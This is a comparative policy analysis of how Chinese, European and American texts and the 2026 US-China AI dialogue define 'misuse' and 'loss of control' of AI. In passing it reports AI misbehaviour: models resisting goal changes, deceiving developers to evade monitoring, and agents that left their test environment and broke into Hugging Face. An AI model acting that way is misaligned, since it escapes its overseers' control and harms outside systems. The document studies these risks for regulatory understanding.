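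The code describes loss of control as the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is close to the second half of Li's definition, which covers oversight and intervention. It is broader than the international report's definition, because the code doesn't require that regaining control be costly. A model that resisted changes to its goals inside its developer's laboratory could meet the code's definition.

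When a provider finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk and assess the model again, until every risk is acceptable. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to a statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. China's filing rules apply to almost any company that offers a chatbot to the public, but the tests they require are mainly for bad content.

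### California and New York

California's SB 53, dated 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), regulates developers of frontier models. In its findings, the legislature mentions catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The international report makes the same distinction.

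The law does not define loss of control separately, so its meaning must be inferred from the provisions that use the idea. One kind of catastrophic risk under the law is a model that evades the control of its developer or user. "Developer or user" is more specific than "humans" or "anyone", and the provision would cover a model that escaped from its developer and was working for a thief. But the risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage.

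Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". An analysis by a California State Assembly committee lists "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" among them. A model that escaped without hurting anyone would not meet that description. It might meet a different one if it deceived its developers to get around monitoring and the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

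Summaries of the law make the reporting duty sound wider than it is. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds major property damage to the harms that make a loss of control reportable. The bill sponsor's office, in a press release on the California State Senate website, mentions only "loss of model control" and gives no threshold of harm. An official who relied on such summaries to compare Chinese and American reporting duties would overstate what California requires.

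Developers have 15 days to report an incident, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, according to the sponsor's office. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Every three months they must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. China's 2023 measures on generative AI exempt such models.

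New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. She and the legislature agreed to bring the text closer to California's. The bill the legislature first passed was stricter in one respect. It counted as a safety incident any case in which a frontier model acted on its own rather than at a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. The bill also listed the "escape" of a model's weights, which is a loss of control over a file and could result from an employee's carelessness.

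### Disagreements among Western authors

Developers use different terms again. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats misuse as the use of a model's dangerous capabilities by people who want to cause harm. It discusses loss of control under "misalignment", and is meant to identify models with enough strategic reasoning and stealth to undermine human control. The framework is therefore about a model's abilities before anyone has lost control of it. The Shanghai tests for deception and self-replication take the same approach.

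Researchers have not settled on a definition either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) collects definitions that refer to humans losing control or oversight, AI actively undermining control, and "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own ends. It finds that many authors never explain what control is or who had it to begin with. It also argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption by AI may be enough. TC260 used the term in much the same way in 2024, when it warned of loss of control in finance, energy and traffic.

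An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called loss of control "poorly defined to date". According to the paper, the term taken literally covers even a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails. To separate such cases from disasters, the paper uses a scale from Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception.

| Band | What happens |
|---|---|
| Deviation | The event causes harm, but less than national-level consequences |
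| Bounded loss of control | The damage is severe and difficult, but not impossible, to contain |
| Strict loss of control | The damage is as severe as it could be, and permanent |

Such a scale would supply the degrees of severity that Li's definition lacks, but a wide scale does not suit every purpose. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, which is about emergency response, keeps the international report's narrow definition so that responders concentrate on catastrophes.

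The role of intent in loss of control is also less simple than the Western categories suggest. The Singapore Consensus says that the causes of loss of control range from accidental to intentional, and it includes people who deliberately release highly autonomous AI. A release by a saboteur would be both malicious use and loss of control. The Singapore Consensus also includes a form of loss of control in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and political influence. This can happen without anyone intending it or any single system malfunctioning. Including this form brings the document close to the broad idea of human control that Arcesati found in the Party's theory journal.

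### Britain's change from "safety" to "security"

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In its announcement, the government emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. It also created a team in the institute to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

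The new name therefore signalled more attention to misuse and less to social harms, but Britain kept working on loss of control. The institute has continued to fund and conduct alignment research, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 misbehaved in one of the institute's test environments in August 2026.

Chinese readers could easily miss the British institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security", since 安全 means both. The term also covers the political content that the institute said it would not address.

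### The definitions side by side

The table compares the main Western and Chinese texts by four questions. In the first column of answers, "misuse" includes malicious use.

| Text | Does misuse require intent? | What is under control? | Who must keep control? | What duty follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | General-purpose AI systems | Anyone at all | None |
| EU code | It names risks by the harm instead | A general-purpose model | Humans, not further specified | Assess the risks and reduce them |
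| California's SB 53 | Yes in the findings; the reporting duty depends on harm | A frontier model | Its developer or user | Publish a framework, report incidents |
| TC260's Framework | The wording varies | AI systems, and knowledge of weapons | Humans, not further specified | None that binds |
| CAC rules and campaigns | No | AI services and their content | Providers | Label, file, test and remove |
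| Li's definition | It does not cover misuse | AI systems | People, not further specified | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | Yes | AI systems | Anyone at all | Voluntary limits, up to suspension |

Usage differs more between researchers and regulators than between China and the West. Shanghai AI Laboratory's usage is closer to the international report's than to the CAC's, and the European code's resembles Li's in some respects. Chinese and Western researchers read each other's papers and test for the same things, whereas regulators write to address the problems they currently face.

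The last column shows a larger gap. China's most detailed duties deal with content and apply before anyone is harmed, since a company must file its chatbot even if nobody complains. California's duty to report loss of control begins after an injury. The European code comes closest to imposing a duty on loss of control before harm occurs, but a company can refuse to sign it and show compliance with the law in another way.

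### Five cases

| Case | Chinese label | Western label | Do the labels match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deepfake used for fraud | 滥用 (misuse) | Malicious use | Yes |
| A model that helps an extremist with weapons | 失控 (loss of control) of knowledge in the Framework; misuse in the Shanghai tests | Malicious use, or CBRN risk | They cross |
| An agent that leaves its test and attacks outside systems | 失控 | Loss of control, if the harm or difficulty is great enough | Yes, but the thresholds differ |
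| A foreign supplier that cuts off chips | An inherent risk; a lack of 自主可控 (self-reliance) | None in AI safety | No |
| A companion chatbot that fosters dependence | 滥用失控 (misuse and loss of control) in draft rules | Risk to autonomy, or manipulation | Partly |

In the first case, a clerk transfers money after a video call with an AI-generated likeness of her manager. The international report would put this under criminal activity with AI-generated content, and the CAC's 2025 campaign against misuse covered impersonations of relatives and celebrities. If the same likeness appeared in an unlabelled joke, the CAC could still call it misuse, but it would not count as malicious under any Western text in the table.

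The fraud is also too small to fall under California's law on frontier models, and the European code deals with manipulation on a much larger scale. European law has a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, which is closer to China's labelling rules. Comparing China's AI rules only with Western frontier safety rules would give the false impression that Western governments ignore deepfakes.

The weapons case causes the most serious confusion. If an extremist gets a model's help with a weapon, the international report and the Shanghai tests class this as malicious use. The Framework classes it as loss of control, because the people who should guard the knowledge no longer control it. An American official who promised his Chinese counterpart to "prevent loss of control" might be thinking of a model that resists shutdown, while the counterpart might be thinking of a terrorist who learns how to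 make a weapon.

California would also exclude some of the risks described in the Framework. The Assembly committee's analysis leaves out information that people can find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to many tasks), so the risk depends on what the model adds. TC260's entry starts with basic theory in the training data, much of which is in any university library. California's approach is better suited to enforcement, since a developer can hardly keep ordinary chemistry secret. But a model can add something by collecting and explaining scattered public facts, and it is unclear how a court would treat such help.

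The third case is the OpenAI agents that left their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. The agents did something OpenAI had not intended, so under Li's definition they were out of control. Wang Lihong of the CAC warned of almost exactly this behaviour on 1 September. Under the May 2026 policy on agents, it would count as operational loss of control.

The event fits Western definitions less easily. The international report's definition would apply only if OpenAI could not have regained control, or could have done so only at extreme cost. On Apollo's scale, the event appears to be a deviation unless its effects reached the national level. In California, a break-in that injured nobody would not be reportable as loss of control, although the separate provision on deception might apply. The first version of New York's bill would have covered the event more easily because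 no user had asked for the attack.

The incident also fits badly with the practice of listing cyberattacks under malicious use, because no criminal was giving the orders. For Hugging Face, though, it was a cyberattack like any other, and the same defences would have helped. The European code handles such a case better because it lists both cyber offence and loss of control and requires providers to assess both.

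The fourth case has no Western counterpart as an AI safety problem. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, published in The Straits Times. The Framework would list this among the inherent risks of AI. If a Chinese model loses its supply of chips, it is no longer 自主可控 (self-reliant and controllable), but its operators can still switch it off as easily as before.

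American officials see the limits as a protection against misuse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Each government can therefore say that it is making AI more secure and that the other is making it less secure. European governments share some of China's concern about dependence on foreign technology, but usually discuss it as "technological sovereignty", outside the code on AI safety.

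Companion chatbots are hard to classify in both vocabularies. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot every night and stops seeing his friends is not misusing it, and if the company designed it to keep him talking, it is working as intended. The CAC's draft rules nevertheless refer to preventing misuse and loss of control. The nearest heading in the international report is "risks to human autonomy", which is a systemic risk. The European code's "harmful manipulation" applies only if the chatbot distorts behaviour on a large scale.

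The duties are more similar than the terms used for the problems they address. A separate California law on companion chatbots, passed in 2025, requires companies to have a plan for users who mention suicide and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. The Chinese draft would require a reminder after two hours for all users. Neither reminder duty depends on whether the problem is called misuse or loss of control.

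### The Bletchley Declaration

Few texts signed by both China and the United States mention both misuse and loss of control. The most important is the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union adopted in November 2023 at the first international summit on AI safety, in Britain. It says that substantial risks may come from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

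The adjective "intentional" would be unnecessary if everyone agreed that misuse was deliberate, so the drafters evidently saw the ambiguity. In Chinese, "intentional misuse" is closer to 恶意使用 (malicious use) than to 滥用 alone. The adjective "unintended" excludes the deliberate release of an autonomous agent by a saboteur, which the Singapore Consensus now counts as a possible cause of loss of control.

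"Issues of control" is a weaker phrase than "loss of control" and could cover a model that is merely hard to steer, but the words after it tie these issues to alignment. The declaration is therefore more precise than Xi's speech of July 2026, in which "loss of control" has no subject. China's agreement to the sentence in 2023 shows that its diplomats could accept the foreign researchers' framing, but not that Chinese ministries adopted it. TC260's Framework used the terms differently the next year.

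### Talks in 2024 and the nuclear statement

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side raised concerns about the "misuse" of AI, "including by China". Geopolitechs thinks this probably referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese side objected to American restrictions, including those on chips.

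The dispute here was over who can misuse AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative refers to misuse by terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs, while the Americans applied the word to government practices that the Chinese authorities consider lawful. California's law also has an exception for government activity. According to the committee's analysis, it excludes lawful activity of the federal government from catastrophic risk. The two sides could easily agree to prevent misuse if the agreement did not cover misuse by states.

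In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Later accounts differ on what humans must control. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes an agreement that a human, not an AI, would always make any decision to use nuclear weapons. CISS writes more broadly that nuclear weapons "must remain under human control", which could extend to the systems that guard, move or aim them. An AI that gave false warning of an attack would not violate the leaders' wording, as long as a person then decided whether to launch.

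CISS hopes to build on the statement by asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle and by taking it to the United Nations. This would be easier than an agreement to limit AI capabilities. CFR expects Chinese officials to distrust such an agreement because they would see it as a form of arms control.

### The 2026 dialogue and its two names

The formal talks stopped after 2024 and resumed only after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to AI Safety in China. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese announcement of 19 May, in which China spoke of promoting AI development and improving AI governance but named no particular danger.

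Trade officials led the China-US AI dialogue. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent held a first session during economic talks between 20 and 23 September, according to the Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. In 2024 the Chinese team came mainly from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The CAC and TC260, which write most of the Chinese definitions, were not in charge of the talks either time.

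When Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September, he used familiar language about AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese account, in which Xi proposes to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and says that AI must stay under human control. In the 2025 Action Plan, the same English pair stood for 误用滥用 (mistaken use and misuse), but Xi's Shanghai speech paired misuse with malicious use, so it is unclear from the English alone which pair he meant. In the Chinese account, Trump supports dialogue and cooperation but does not repeat the words on misuse or control.

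The summit produced two names for the same talks.

| | Chinese version | American version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 中美人工智能对话 (China-US AI dialogue) | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Subject | AI-related risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents | A bilateral communication channel for incidents |
| Next session | November | By November |

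The Chinese version comes from Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the American one from a White House fact sheet, which AFP describes in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In the fact sheet, the White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to say "SI" instead of AI. Chinese officials did not adopt the term. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke of "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reports that the ministry had said only that it respected the American change of wording.

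The American name is likely to mislead readers who know the research literature. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a future AI far more capable than people, but the Trump administration uses it for all AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses both senses. It explains SI as what people commonly call AI, then quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who doubts that humanity could control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. It also quotes a member of Congress who wants to ban "artificial superintelligence", presumably in the researchers' sense.

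"Control" is just as ambiguous in American usage. In the same article, Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, meaning government regulation. A week before the dialogue's planned second session, his treasury secretary praised an agreement to keep humans in charge of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two presidents, but their positions could be consistent with each other, since Trump was speaking of control over companies and Xi of control over machines.

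### What the two sides have discussed since

Neither version of the September agreement mentions misuse or loss of control. Its subject is "risks", and the channel is for "incidents" (事件). TC260 uses the same Chinese word for incidents in which AI goes out of control, but the word alone would equally cover a terrorist attack using AI. This breadth may have helped the two sides agree. But they would have to decide during an emergency whether an event qualified, unless they had agreed on this beforehand.

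Bessent has said the possible topics include AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These two topics correspond closely to the Framework's two different uses of "loss of control", and the two governments can discuss both without agreeing on a label. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he added the testing of advanced models before release and ways to keep "human judgment firmly in command".

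Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. Bessent also described its scope in two ways, first mentioning "any military decisions" and then saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The second version could allow an armed drone to choose a single target by itself.

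Xi's remarks on the same day were more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account, in which Xi asks both countries to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". Control is a stronger word than involvement, because an officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may not control it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns of this danger in the VOA article, where he says that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

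The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the session cover what developers must do before they release a system. This would be a harder subject than the September agreement. Two governments can set up a channel for "incidents" without defining the word, but before requiring developers to test for loss of control, they must decide whether the term refers to a model that evades its operators or one with dangerous knowledge of chemistry.
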